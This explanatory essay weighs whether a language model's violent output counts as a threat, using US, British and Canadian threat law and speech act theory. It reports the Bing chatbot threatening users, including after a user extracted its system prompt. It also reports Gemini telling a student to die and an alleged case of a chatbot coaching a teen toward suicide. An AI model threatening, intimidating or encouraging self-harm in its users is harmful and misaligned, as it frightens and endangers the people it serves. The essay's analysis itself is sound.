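# When is a model's threatening output a real threat? Legal tests and speech act theory

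## Why is it hard to say whether a model's violent words are a threat?

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and writes new text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use chatbots that run on language models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, for stories, letters, summaries and conversation, so violent words appear in their output for many reasons. Two bodies of thought, both developed with human speakers in mind, bear on whether those words are a threat. American courts have spent decades working out which threatening statements fall outside the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech. Philosophers of language have developed speech act theory, which studies what people do in speaking, such as promising, warning or threatening.

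### Bing in 2023, Gemini in 2024

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of users a version of its search engine Bing with a built-in chatbot. Marvin von Hagen, a student from Germany, got the chatbot to print its system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before a conversation and that users do not normally see. He then asked what it thought of him, and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. *Bing*, a blog post by Willison (2023), includes the full reply. The chatbot said its rules mattered more, and added "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". It ended by asking von Hagen not to hack it again, said it would report him to the authorities if he did, and added a smiling emoji. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* describes a blunter case from the same weeks. The chatbot wrote "I can blackmail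 you, I can threaten you, I can hack you" to Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, and then the messages disappeared from the screen.

On a quick reading, the reply to von Hagen is a conditional threat, but comparing it with the leaked system prompt makes it hard to say what "harm" refers to. The sentence about harm continues into a second exception, for users who request harmful content. The reply then lists what will happen in that case: the task with a disclaimer, a harmless summary of search results, or a similar but harmless task. Those options come almost word for word from Microsoft's safety rules in the prompt. The only definite action promised in the reply, a report to the authorities, is lawful.

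Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week, partly attributed episodes like these to sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model and provoke replies outside its "designed tone". That explanation fits the von Hagen exchange poorly, because the reply opens with "Hello, this is Bing", a greeting that the system prompt reserved for the start of a conversation.

The second output is shorter and much harsher. In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the difficulties aging adults face. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* quotes the reply, which began "This is for you, human. You and only you." It called Reddy a burden on society and a stain on the universe, and ended "Please die. Please." Reddy said the message scared him for more than a day and compared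 it to one individual threatening another. Google called the message "non-sensical" and said it broke the company's policies.

The message contains a wish for Reddy's death and a request that he bring it about, but no statement that Gemini or anyone else will do anything to him. Most people would still react as Reddy did, and the headline also used the word "threatening". His fear was real, but fear can't be the whole test, because a medical diagnosis or a storm warning can frighten a person just as badly.

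### What makes a threat a "true" one

The legal definition comes from *Virginia v. Black* (2003), a case about cross burning. The U.S. Supreme Court defined true threats as statements by which a speaker means to communicate "a serious expression of an intent to commit an act ..." against a particular person or group. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which also covers nonviolent threats such as blackmail, or threatening to expose someone or call the police. In the message to Lazar, the chatbot also said what it "can" do, whereas in a plain threat it would say what it will do.

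A statement must be serious to count as a "true threat". In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the word "true" distinguishes these statements from jokes, exaggeration and anything else that, in context, conveys no real possibility of violence. The Court's example of a statement that isn't a true threat is "I am going to kill you for showing up late", which listeners would understand as exaggeration.

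A statement can be a threat even if the speaker does not intend to carry it out. This follows from the reasons the Supreme Court gave in *Virginia v. Black* for letting states ban threats. A ban protects people from the fear of violence, from the disruption that fear causes, and from the chance that the violence will happen. Only the last reason depends on what the speaker will do. A man who phones his neighbor and promises to burn her house down causes the first two harms even if he never meant to do it.

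Words can be a true threat even if the speaker has no plan to carry them out, so the Bing reply can't be dismissed just because a search engine was never going to hurt anyone. The system prompt confined the chatbot's actions to the chat box, and von Hagen told TIME that he did not feel personally at risk because the tool's capabilities were limited. Whether a reader sees a real possibility of violence in the words may depend on whether they know about these limits.

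### Incitement, encouragement and abuse

A newcomer can easily mistake three other kinds of speech for threats. The four differ in who would commit the violence and who would suffer it.

Someone who incites wants other people to act. The Free Speech Center's *Incitement to Imminent Lawless Action* traces the American rule to *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned a Klan officer's conviction. A state may punish advocacy only if the speaker directs it to "inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and it is likely to have that result. If a chatbot urged a user to attack his landlord tonight, the danger to the landlord would come from the user, and the landlord might never see the words. Gemini's message addressed one reader and concerned only that reader, so it did not incite anyone against another person.

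Encouraging self-harm is closer to what happened to Reddy, because the listener is also the victim. In British law, section 184 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* makes it a crime to do something capable of encouraging or assisting another person's serious self-harm, with the intention of doing so, even if no one comes to harm. The Public Defender Service's *The Online Safety Act 2023* lists threatening communications as a separate offence, which came into effect on the same day in January 2024, and notes that encouraging suicide is also a crime. Under section 184, threatening someone into self-harm counts as encouraging it, so a single message may be both a threat and an encouragement. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains a replacement for section 184 that was not yet in force in the summer of 2026.

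American courts are already hearing claims of this kind about chatbots. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a father alleges that Gemini coached his son through a series of violent "missions" that ended in the son's suicide. If the allegation is true, the harm came from guidance that the son followed, which need not have included a threat.

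Finally, abuse is speech that insults or degrades, and it need not point to any future violence. United States law protects much of it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a separate opinion in *Counterman* reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, says that the First Amendment covers speech that is "vituperative, abusive and inexact". An exception is "fighting words", personal insults that are inherently likely to provoke an ordinary listener to violence. Even then, the expected violence comes from the person insulted, whereas a threat points to violence against its target.

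By these distinctions, most of the Gemini message is abuse, and its last lines encourage the reader to die. But for a reader who was alone and already thinking of suicide, as the Reddys pointed out, "please die" could still do more damage than many real threats.

The wording alone does not settle whether a message is a threat. In *Counterman*, Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. One read "You're not being good for human relations. Die." By itself, this is hardly different from what Gemini produced. But Counterman opened a new account each time she blocked him, and he wrote of "physical sightings" of her, so she believed he was following her. The Colorado trial court looked at all the circumstances and found a true threat. The U.S. Supreme Court later vacated the judgment because the state had not had to show that Counterman was aware his words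 might seem threatening, but it treated the messages as a good illustration of the harm that threats do. A command to die can also announce violence when the sender seems to be following the recipient. Gemini's message came once, in the middle of a homework session, and not from a person who seemed to be following the user.

### What a company's rules can ignore

Google did not have to decide whether the message was a threat before condemning it. A harm policy is the set of written rules by which a developer or platform decides what a model may produce or what content it removes, and the company can choose those rules as it likes. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* say that Gemini should not encourage or enable dangerous activities, and they list instructions for suicide as an example. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, which sets the rules for users, lists intimidation,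 abuse and insults in one entry and violence and its incitement in another. Under rules like these, a message can be unacceptable whether or not it is a threat. CBS News described the breach in Reddy's case as encouraging a dangerous activity.

A policy that bars every threatening sentence will also bar crime novels and police reports, so policy writers still need a way to tell which sentences are dangerous. The leaked Bing prompt, for example, said that the chatbot could write poems and stories, but it also listed "acting" among the conditions a user might create to rationalize harmful content. Role-play, in which the user and the model each speak as a character, was therefore both a product feature and a possible way to elicit harmful content.

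### One sentence in six settings

Tone observes that a single AI system can answer searches, keep a user company, deal with customers for a business, or act in the world as an agent. The same words serve a different purpose in each of these settings. The sentence "I know where you live, and I will hurt you on Friday" seems to have everything a threat needs, including a speaker, a victim, an injury and a date, but a language model might produce it in any of them.

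- A user asks for a crime story, and the villain says the sentence to a frightened witness. The witness does not exist.
- A user has been talking for weeks to a companion character, a persona that an app keeps up from one conversation to the next. The character turns jealous and addresses the sentence to the user, who does have an address.
- A user asks for a summary of the day's email. One message is from a stranger and contains the sentence, and the summary repeats it.
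- A user asks for help with a message to a former partner. The model drafts the sentence, and the user intends to send it.
- A user wants wording for a sign to carry at a march outside a politician's office. Friday is election day, and "hurt" may mean nothing worse than losing votes.
- An AI agent, which is a model connected to tools that let it act without a person approving each step, writes the sentence in an email and sends it to a real person.

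The twelve words are the same in every case, but "I" and "you" refer to different people. In the story, both are invented. In the email summary, "I" is the stranger who wrote the original message and "you" is the user who asked for the summary, so leaving the sentence out would hide a danger from the user. In the draft, "I" is the user, and the former partner has not seen it yet. The draft could still be punishable, since Sotomayor notes in the opinion on FindLaw that a threat need not reach its subject to be punished. With the companion, "you" could be the user or the part the user is playing, and the user may not be sure which. The agent's email is the hardest to interpret because the recipient will assume that somebody wrote it, but there may be no person who chose the words or even read them before they were sent.

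These problems seldom come up together with a human speaker. Someone who says "I will hurt you" in person normally speaks for himself and means the person he is addressing, and listeners recognize the exceptions (actors, people reading a letter aloud) from cues they learned in childhood. A model's output often arrives without those cues, or with cues that only one party can see. If someone shares a screenshot of the villain's line without the request that produced it, readers can't tell it from the agent's email.

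The six settings raise two questions. The first is whether anyone made a threat, or the words only depicted, reported or prepared one. The second is whose state of mind matters, if anyone's: that of the user who asked for the words, the developer who built the system, the person who reads the words, or the model itself, if it has one.

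## Does the law look at what the speaker meant or at what the listener heard?

American courts look at both. Whether words are a threat depends on what they convey to the recipient, but whether the state may punish the speaker also depends on his state of mind. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court gives the example of an anonymous letter that reads "I'm going to kill you", sent by someone who wrongly believes the recipient will take it as a joke. The letter is a threat whatever its author believed, but he has not necessarily committed a crime.

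Courts judge the words by an objective-listener standard, which asks how a reasonable person who knows the context would understand them. They also use a subjective-intent standard, which asks what the speaker meant, knew or consciously risked.

The reasonable person may react differently from the actual recipient. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *Elonis*, warned against letting an "eggshell observer", someone unusually easy to frighten, decide which speech is lawful. By the same logic, a death threat is still a threat even if it does not frighten the recipient.

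The Supreme Court took from 1969 to 2023 to put this arrangement together, and the justices still disagree about it.

### A remark about a rifle

On August 27, 1966, an 18-year-old named Watts joined a discussion about police brutality at a rally on the Washington Monument grounds. When somebody suggested that the young people should get more education before giving their views, Watts answered that he had to report for his Army physical the following Monday and was not going. He said that if they ever made him carry a rifle, President Lyndon Johnson was "the first man I want to get in my sights." An Army counterintelligence investigator who heard him reported it. A jury convicted Watts under a 1917 law against threatening the President, and an appeals court upheld the conviction 2–1.

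In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Watts's lawyer had pointed out that Watts made the remark during a political debate, that it depended on an event he vowed would never happen, and that he and the crowd both laughed afterwards. The justices agreed that, given the context, the conditional wording and the listeners' reaction, they could read the remark only as a "very crude offensive method of stating a political opposition" to the President.

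That reasoning does not depend on what Watts privately intended. The appeals court judges had disagreed about whether "willfully" in the 1917 law required him to intend to carry out his threat. The Supreme Court had "grave doubts" about the view that it did not, but left the question open because the government first had to prove a true "threat" and had failed to do so.

Conditional wording usually matters less than it did for Watts. A dictionary definition quoted in *Elonis* describes threatening as declaring, "usually conditionally", an intention to injure. "Pay me or I'll burn your shop" is conditional but clearly not hyperbole. Watts's condition made his remark unthreatening because he had just said the condition would never be met. A condition that the target has to satisfy, such as the Bing chatbot's "unless you harm me first", can leave a statement just as menacing. The laughter also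 needs careful interpretation, because it came from the discussion group and the target of the remark was not there to react.

Justice William O. Douglas, concurring, collected older cases in which courts had paid much less attention to context. In one story, a fifteenth-century innkeeper whose inn was called the Crown promised to make his son "heir to the Crown" if he behaved. A court found that the innkeeper had imagined the death of the king, and he was executed as a traitor. In 1918, an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who wished President Wilson in hell and said he would put him there if he had the power.

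### Tone Dougie

In May 2010 Anthony Elonis's wife left him, taking their two young children. He began posting violent rap lyrics on Facebook under the name "Tone Dougie". He included disclaimers that the lyrics were "fictitious", and he told another user that the writing was therapeutic. He also posted a photograph, captioned "I wish", of himself holding a toy knife to a co-worker's neck at a Halloween event at the amusement park where he worked. The park fired him.

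One of Elonis's posts adapted a comedy sketch that he and his wife had watched together. In the original, a comedian explains that it is illegal to say you want to kill the President but legal to explain that saying so is illegal. Elonis replaced the President with his wife. He named a cornfield behind her house as the best place to fire a mortar launcher from and included a diagram. The details of the house were accurate. At the bottom he linked to the original video and wrote "Art is about pushing limits."

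Elonis's wife was "extremely afraid" for her life, and a state court granted her a three-year protection order. Elonis then posted a verse in which he asked whether the folded order was "thick enough to stop a bullet" and said the judge needed an education in the law of true threats. In later posts, he imagined a shooting at a kindergarten and cutting the throat of an FBI agent who had come to his door.

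At trial Elonis said that he was imitating the rapper Eminem, some of whose lyrics fantasize about killing his ex-wife. Elonis's wife and co-workers said that they had taken the posts seriously. The judge told the jury to apply an objective test, which was whether a reasonable person would foresee that the statement's recipients would take it as a serious expression of an intention to injure or kill. The prosecutor told the jury that "it doesn't matter what he thinks". The jury convicted him on four of five counts, and he received a sentence of three years and eight months.

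The Supreme Court reversed. The federal threats law that Elonis was convicted under does not mention any state of mind, but courts usually read into such a law whatever mental state is needed to separate wrongful conduct from innocent conduct. Sending a message is innocent in itself but can be wrongful if the message is threatening, so Chief Justice John Roberts concluded that the mental state requirement must cover the message's threatening character. A sender meets the requirement if they intend the message as a threat or know that the recipient will view it as one, but not if they merely should have known.

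*Elonis* interpreted one federal statute and did not address the First Amendment. Congress could still have rewritten the statute, and a state with its own threats law could keep using an objective test. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, recalled eight years later that people had expected the case to answer the constitutional question. Thomas complained that the Court had discarded the rule used in nine federal appeals courts without replacing it, which left "everyone from appellate judges to everyday Facebook users" uncertain. The majority had not decided whether recklessness would be enough for a conviction.

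Elonis gained little from winning. According to The Popehat Report, a legal newsletter, a lower court decided that the faulty jury instruction had made no difference, so his conviction stood. He served his sentence, and a court later convicted him of new threats and sentenced him to another 151 months. The later crime can't prove what he meant in 2010, but it makes his wife's reading of the posts seem more plausible than his.

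### Four states of mind

The gap that *Elonis* left makes sense only to a reader who knows how criminal law ranks states of mind. An offence's mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind it requires. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the four levels in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), and one ambiguous message can illustrate all of them.

Suppose Mark usually drives his colleague Julie home. They quarrel at work, he shoves her, and an hour later he texts her, "Enjoy your walk home tonight." The week before, Julie had told him that a stranger had followed her along that route. The text could be a sulky way of saying that she has lost her lift. But if a reasonable person who knew about the shove and the stranger would read it as a threat of violence, it passes the objective test, and Mark's liability then depends on his state of mind.

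- Purpose: Mark wants Julie to be afraid that he will be waiting for her.
- Knowledge: He only wants the last word, but he is practically certain that she will take the text as a threat.
- Recklessness: It occurs to him that she may well take it as a threat. He has no good reason to run that risk, and he presses send anyway.
- Negligence: The thought never crosses his mind, though it would have crossed the mind of any reasonable person who knew what he knew.

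Julie receives the same five words and has the same walk home in every version. Mark could be bluffing and still act with purpose.

Unlike the other mental states on the scale, negligence describes what was missing from Mark's mind, and a court finds it by asking what a reasonable person would have thought. This is why the U.S. Supreme Court treats negligence as an objective standard, and why a jury instruction like the one in *Elonis* lets a jury convict people for carelessness.

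In practice, neighboring mental states are hard to tell apart because prosecutors rarely have direct evidence of what a speaker thought. They would have to infer Mark's state of mind from whatever evidence he left. A text to a friend saying "that'll scare her" would suggest purpose. If Julie had replied "are you threatening me?" and he had sent the same words again, he could hardly deny knowing about the risk.

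### Three positions in *Counterman*

Some of Counterman's messages to the singer were banal ("Good morning sweetheart"), and in others he asked whether he had seen her in a white Jeep. One read "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you." She stopped walking alone and cancelled some of her performances. Colorado charged him under a law against repeated communications that cause the recipient serious emotional distress and would do the same to a reasonable person. The messages were the state's only evidence, and prosecutors had to show only that a reasonable person would find them threatening.

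Seven of the nine justices held that the First Amendment requires more than the objective test. The Popehat Report's *Supreme Court Clarifies "True Threats" First Amendment Exception* divides the seven into two groups. Five, led by Elena Kagan, thought recklessness was enough in any true-threats case. Sonia Sotomayor and Neil Gorsuch agreed that it was enough for Counterman, who had made repeated and unwelcome contact, but did not join the general rule. Amy Coney Barrett and Thomas dissented and would have kept the objective test.

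For a single text like Mark's, Kagan's rule allows punishment on the first three rungs. Sotomayor's would allow it only on the first two, and Barrett's on all four.

Kagan accepted that Counterman's messages could be threats whatever he thought of them, and that the Constitution does not protect threats. But she worried about people who never threaten anyone. A speaker who is unsure what counts as a threat, fears that a court will mistake his words for one, or cannot afford the legal bill may "swallow words that are in fact not true threats." Lawyers call this a chilling effect. If prosecutors have to prove a guilty state of mind, honest speakers have less reason to keep quiet.

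Kagan admitted that, under this protection, some people who made real threats will go free because the state cannot prove what they were thinking. She thought the protection justified this because the Court already accepts a similar tradeoff elsewhere. A public figure who sues over a damaging falsehood, for example, must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

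Kagan stopped at recklessness because she reasoned that each stricter standard would let more people who have made threats go free, while probably adding less protection for innocent speech than the last. A reckless speaker has also done worse than make a mistake, since he saw the danger to another person and accepted it. Incitement law requires intent, but she attributed that to incitement's close resemblance to ordinary political protest. She thought most speech near the border of threats was further from politics.

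Kagan considered an accidental threat a true threat, though one that the Constitution sometimes forbids punishing. Sotomayor disagreed that it was a true threat at all, because threatening someone is "an intentional act". The wording of the definition in *Virginia v. Black* supports her, since it refers to what the speaker "means to communicate". Kagan replied that the intent language in *Black* came from the Virginia law under review, which required an intent to intimidate.

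History matters to Sotomayor because courts are supposed to keep the unprotected categories of speech within their traditional limits. An English statute of 1754 made it a capital crime to "knowingly" send a letter threatening murder, and a leading treatise described the offenders as people who set out to create terror. She noted that no other justice had found a historical case that directly raised the question and held the speaker's state of mind irrelevant. Barrett instead read the early American statutes as objective tests. She added that even if the statutes did require intent, that would settle little, because a legislature can always require more than the Constitution does.

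Sotomayor's most awkward example for the majority is a speech by NAACP leader Charles Evers, who told a crowd during a civil rights boycott that if anyone went into the boycotted stores, "we're gonna break your damn neck." In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected his speeches. Evers must have been aware of some risk that listeners would feel threatened, so on Sotomayor's reading he would have lost under a recklessness rule. Kagan's majority opinion cites the 1982 decision but does not discuss those words. Sotomayor also warned that a prosecutor who can't prove the intent needed for incitement could charge the same speech as a threat.

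She proposed that if recklessness remained the standard, courts could borrow the stricter version from the law on defaming public figures. They would ask whether the speaker was highly aware that his words were probably threatening, or at least had serious doubts about them. Under that version, Mark would not be liable if he had thought there was only a small chance that Julie would misread his text. Gorsuch joined much of her opinion, but not the part where she argued that intent must mean purpose or knowledge.

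Barrett thought the objective test already protected innocent speakers because the category of true threats is narrow, leaving out speech that is merely offensive or unpopular, and because the reasonable listener must know the whole context. Her best evidence is *Watts*, in which the Court cleared a young man who had talked about shooting the President, and the Court did not need to ask what he meant.

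As an example of how to consider context, she pointed to the Colorado Supreme Court's decision in *People in the Interest of R.D.* (2020), which gives juries a non-exhaustive list of five factors.

1. The statement's role in any broader exchange, including the events around it.
2. The medium or platform, with its particular conventions and features.
3. How the speaker conveyed the statement, for instance anonymously or under a name, in private or in public.
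4. The relationship between the speaker and the recipient.
5. The reaction of the people for whom the speaker intended the statement, or who would foreseeably receive it.

A jury could apply all of these to the message that Gemini sent Vidhay Reddy. He received it in private while doing homework, there was no history of hostility, and it scared him. The jury could establish these facts without deciding what, if anything, Gemini meant. Courts can therefore apply the objective half of the American test to machine-generated text unchanged, but to apply the subjective half they must examine somebody's state of mind.

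How much the objective test endangers lawful speech is partly an empirical question, and neither side had much evidence. Kagan relied on earlier judges' predictions about cautious speakers and did not point to people whom objective tests had silenced. Barrett observed that most appeals courts and state high courts that had considered such tests had upheld them, yet Counterman's lawyers struggled to name past prosecutions that came close to punishing protected speech. She called their silence telling, but it is weaker evidence than she suggests, because past prosecutions would not include people who kept quiet out of fear.

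Her argument from context also depends on whether jurors understand that context. In *Watts* it was easy to grasp, because the speaker was joking at a rally and the crowd laughed. Juries may be much worse at interpreting an unfamiliar style of music or online community. Sotomayor cited research on rap to argue that racial and cultural stereotypes can affect whether people perceive speech as dangerous.

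### What courts did with the ruling

In June 2024 the Colorado Court of Appeals sent Counterman's case back, giving him the right to a new trial, because the first jury had been told not to consider his state of mind.

The decision's broader effects were smaller than many scholars had predicted. *True Threats, Public Safety, and Free Speech* (Birnholtz and Kugler, 2026) is the first empirical study of how federal and state courts have responded to the decision. It covers the effects on jury instructions, convictions, stalking and harassment statutes, and protective orders, which are court orders that keep one person away from another. Critics had feared that stalkers who were delusional, or said they were, would escape conviction, and that courts would strike down stalking laws.

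Birnholtz and Kugler found that the ruling changed hardly anything in federal courts. Jury instructions stayed much the same, and the ruling led to no overturned convictions. It sometimes helped prosecutors, because courts cited it to justify letting juries see damaging evidence of what a defendant intended. Once the state has to prove what was in the speaker's mind, evidence of it becomes relevant, however bad it makes him look. A defendant who asks for a subjective test may therefore have his other messages read out in court.

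State courts were less uniform. Some vacated convictions, including Counterman's, because juries had received the wrong instructions. None had struck down a stalking or harassment statute.

The law is least settled on protective orders. Barrett had warned that victims would now need proof, often hard to get, that the person who threatened them expected to cause fear. Birnholtz and Kugler report that most states that have faced the question do not apply *Counterman* to these orders, but a minority have applied its recklessness standard in civil cases. They call the present position precarious because it depends on state courts assuming that *Counterman* does not govern civil cases and that many stalking laws are separate from the law of threats. Both assumptions are open to challenge, and courts have begun to disagree about them.

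The second assumption comes from confusion in the case itself about what the Colorado law prohibits. Barrett wrote in her dissent that Counterman was convicted under a law "that prohibits true threats". *The First Amendment Problem of Stalking*, an article in the California Law Review, calls this plainly incorrect because the law concerns stalking, and attributes the same mistake to all but two of the justices. Stalking can consist entirely of cheerful greetings if they continue after the recipient has tried to stop them. Kagan worried about punishing someone for one clumsy sentence, but that risk is much lower when the speaker has sent hundreds of messages and the recipient has repeatedly blocked his accounts.

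Brusie (2025), in *The Mens Rea of True Threats*, would use this difference to apply an objective test to repeated or sustained threatening speech and require knowledge for a conviction based on a single statement. The proposal would make Counterman easier to convict than he is now and Mark harder to convict. It fits Kagan's reasoning about chilled speech fairly well, but it would not protect the target of a single terrifying letter whose sender was only reckless.

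### Britain and Canada

British law also combines a question about the words with one about the speaker. Section 181 of the Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to send a message that conveys a threat of death or serious harm if the sender intends someone who encounters it to fear that the threat will be carried out, or is reckless about whether they will. Recklessness is therefore enough, as in *Counterman*, but the sender disregards a slightly different risk: that someone will fear the threat will be carried out, rather than that others will view his words as threatening violence. The offence also covers some threats that aren't violent, because serious harm includes serious financial loss.

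Canadian law requires prosecutors to prove more. In *R. v. McRae* (2013), a man in jail had talked to fellow inmates about harming people connected with his case, including the prosecutor. The Supreme Court of Canada asked first whether a reasonable person, fully aware of the circumstances, would have perceived his words as a threat of death or bodily harm. It then asked whether he meant them to intimidate or to be taken seriously. That second requirement is closer to Sotomayor's position than to Kagan's. But the speaker need not have meant his words to reach the people he talked about harming, so boasting to a cellmate can be enough. A man who wants his cellmates to believe him can also meet this requirement without wanting to frighten any of them.

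### Mistakes in both directions

A subjective test lets some real threats go unpunished. Barrett described three speakers who might benefit from it: a delusional one who does not realize how his words sound, a devious one who takes care to deny it, and a lucky one who leaves no evidence. The delusional speaker is the hardest case for Kagan's rule. Somebody who believes that a stranger secretly loves him may treat every blocked account as part of the courtship. He knows that she keeps blocking him, but he may not know that she is afraid of him. A clueless speaker, such as Mark at the negligence level, is a milder case.

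The devious speaker is harder to spot. Elonis's disclaimers fit an amateur rapper making clear that he was writing fiction and a man preparing his defence equally well, though the link he posted under one of his verses to an article about freedom of speech could suggest the latter. If such disclaimers automatically protected the speaker, any harasser could copy them.

These errors harm the targets of threats. Norton (2025), who discloses that she helped represent Colorado in *Counterman*, stresses in *Fear and Free Speech* that many targets have no access to evidence of the speaker's state of mind. A woman who opens an anonymous letter, for example, has only the letter to judge by. Sotomayor's answer to this concern was that juries routinely infer intent from words and conduct, and that criminal law has long-standing rules for defendants with delusions. The federal cases that Birnholtz and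 Kugler studied support her view so far, but a study of court decisions can't count the victims who never went to the police or the cases that prosecutors decided not to bring.

An objective test has the opposite problem, because it can convict people who threatened nobody. Sotomayor's examples are a high school student who sends a classmate violent song lyrics, a drunken joke in bad taste, and an angry comment under a news story. Members of religious and cultural minorities may use expressions that outsiders misread. Online readers often can't hear a tone of voice or see a facial expression, and a remark made to friends can reach strangers who don't know the friends' sense of humor. The reasonable listener is supposed to know all of this, but the jurors who apply the test may not.

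How serious either error is depends on its consequences. A misunderstood joker who receives a protective order must stay away from one person, which is unpleasant but bearable, whereas a criminal conviction may send him to prison. Justice Barrett, in dissent, would have let legislatures account for this difference by requiring a more culpable state of mind for crimes than for civil remedies. Most state courts that have ruled on protective orders since 2023 have in effect kept that distinction.

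## What does speech act theory say a threat is, and what is an insincere one?

Kagan and Sotomayor disagreed in *Counterman* about whether a person can make a true threat by accident. They disagreed partly about what threatening is, which philosophers of language have also debated for decades, usually by modeling threats on promises.

### Saying, threatening and frightening

Speech act theory began with J. L. Austin, whose 1955 Harvard lectures were published as *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Austin objected to the assumption that saying something always means stating a fact. A man who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet, not describing one. Austin had heard that American evidence law recognizes this difference. A witness who repeats such words is reporting what somebody did, so the hearsay rule does not exclude her testimony.

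Austin separated three layers in an utterance. Take a sentence from Blanco Salgueiro's *Cómo hacer cosas malas con palabras* ("How to do bad things with words", 2008): "If I were you, I'd leave town." The locutionary act is saying words that mean the speaker would leave town in the hearer's place. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, which might be giving friendly advice or making a threat. The perlocutionary effect is what the speaker brings about by saying them. The hearer may get scared and pack, or may laugh at the speaker.

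The same sentence, with the same meaning, can be used to perform different illocutionary acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. Whether the hearer is frightened also doesn't determine which act the speaker performs.

### What changes when a promise becomes a threat

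The best-known account of an illocutionary act is John Searle's analysis of promising in his 1969 book *Speech Acts*. *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?* (Ogleznev, 2019) sets out Searle's nine conditions. The sentence "I'll come to your house on Saturday" can illustrate them. A nurse might say it to a lonely patient, and a loan shark might say it to a man who has missed a payment.

| Searle's condition | The nurse's promise | The loan shark's threat |
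|---|---|---|
| 1. Conditions for speaking and understanding are normal | They share a language, and neither is acting or joking | The same |
| 2. The speaker expresses a proposition | That she will come on Saturday | That he will come on Saturday |
| 3. It concerns the speaker's own future act | Her visit | His visit, and whatever he does there |
| 4. The hearer wants the act, and the speaker believes so | The patient wants company | The debtor dreads the visit, and the loan shark knows it |
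| 5. The act is not obviously going to happen anyway | She doesn't normally work on Saturdays | He doesn't normally call on Saturdays |
| 6. The speaker intends to do it (the sincerity condition) | She intends to come | He intends to come |
| 7. The speaker intends the words to create an obligation (the essential condition) | She now owes the patient a visit | He owes the debtor nothing and wants to intimidate him |
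| 8. The speaker intends the hearer to recognize 6 and 7 from the words | The patient should see that she means to come and has bound herself | The debtor should see that he means to come and means to intimidate |
| 9. The rules of the language fit the sentence to this use | She could add "I promise" | He has no equivalent formula |

The main changes are in conditions 4 and 7. As Searle put it, people promise to do something for you and threaten to do something to you. An Indiana University page on threats quotes a 1949 description of a threat as "an unwelcome promise".

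The claim that threats create no obligation is more controversial. A promise gives the hearer a claim on the speaker, so only the patient can release the nurse from hers. The debtor has no such claim, and he is unlikely to object if nothing happens on Saturday. But Kissine (2008), in *From predictions to promises*, maintains that threats commit a speaker no less than promises do, because people stop believing someone who never carries them out. In a later paper, *Promises, threats, and the foundations of speech act theory*, Blanco Salgueiro also denies that the two differ fundamentally over obligation.

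Kissine discusses a 2004 experiment by Verbrugge and colleagues that seems to count against his view. Participants read conditional promises and threats, such as a teacher's warning that chattering pupils would have to stand in the corridor. When told that the condition had been met, they were less likely to conclude that a threatened punishment would follow than that a promised reward would. The gap was much smaller when they reasoned in reverse, for example from a pupil standing in the corridor to whether the pupil had chattered. Verbrugge and colleagues inferred that threats commit the speaker less than promises do. Kissine answers that carrying out a threat after it has failed to deter often does the speaker more harm than good, so people who know nothing else about the speaker expect him not to follow through.

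His explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured only what people expect a speaker to do, and people can expect a speaker to do something he doesn't owe to anyone. A loan shark who stays at home on Saturday damages his reputation but doesn't wrong the debtor. A threat therefore still involves "commitment" in Kissine's sense, but it doesn't give the hearer a claim to have it carried out.

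### Who controls the harm?

Warnings and predictions can also mention future harm. In *Is that a threat?*, Schiller imagines two people approaching each other on a rope bridge. One calls out, "If you try to cross the bridge it will break!" This is a warning, because the speaker doesn't control whether the bridge breaks. If he calls out "If you cross I'll push you!", the harm depends on a choice he has yet to make, and he seems to be threatening the other person.

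Control here means more than causing the harm. A woman whose sweater is full of static electricity is only warning people when she tells them that she will zap them if they come closer. According to Schiller, *Threatening Revisited* (Fraser, 1998) distinguishes threats from warnings by whether the speaker would do the harm intentionally. A prediction requires neither control nor a wish to change anyone's behavior, as when a doctor tells a patient that his knee will hurt on Friday.

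Schiller uses game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what other people do, to show what a threat changes. Biggs can take the last slice of pizza or leave it for Wedge, who also wants it. If he takes it, he gets 5 points and she gets 0. If he leaves it, he gets 0 and she gets 3, so he will take it. Then Wedge says, "If you take the pizza I'll punch you." If Biggs believes her, taking the slice is now worth −10 to him, and he does better to leave it. Luke, a bystander, could also tell Biggs that Wedge will punch him, but that would only be a warning, because Luke doesn't decide what Wedge does.

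The threat can deter Biggs even if he isn't certain that Wedge will punch him. If he puts the probability of a punch at *p*, the slice is worth 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 5 − 15*p*, which falls below zero once *p* exceeds one third. Wedge may not intend to hit him, since she would risk arrest and the pizza would land on the floor. But the calculation uses Biggs's belief about what she will do, not her intention, so a bluff can work as well as a sincere threat.

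Speakers can also hide their control over the harm they threaten. In one of Schiller's examples, a man hears that his opponent in a lawsuit is going to see a lawyer and remarks that this is a "great way to trip over a log and break your knee". The remark is worded as a warning about an accident. Schiller calls such cases covert threats and suspects they are more common than open ones, partly because the speaker can deny them afterwards.

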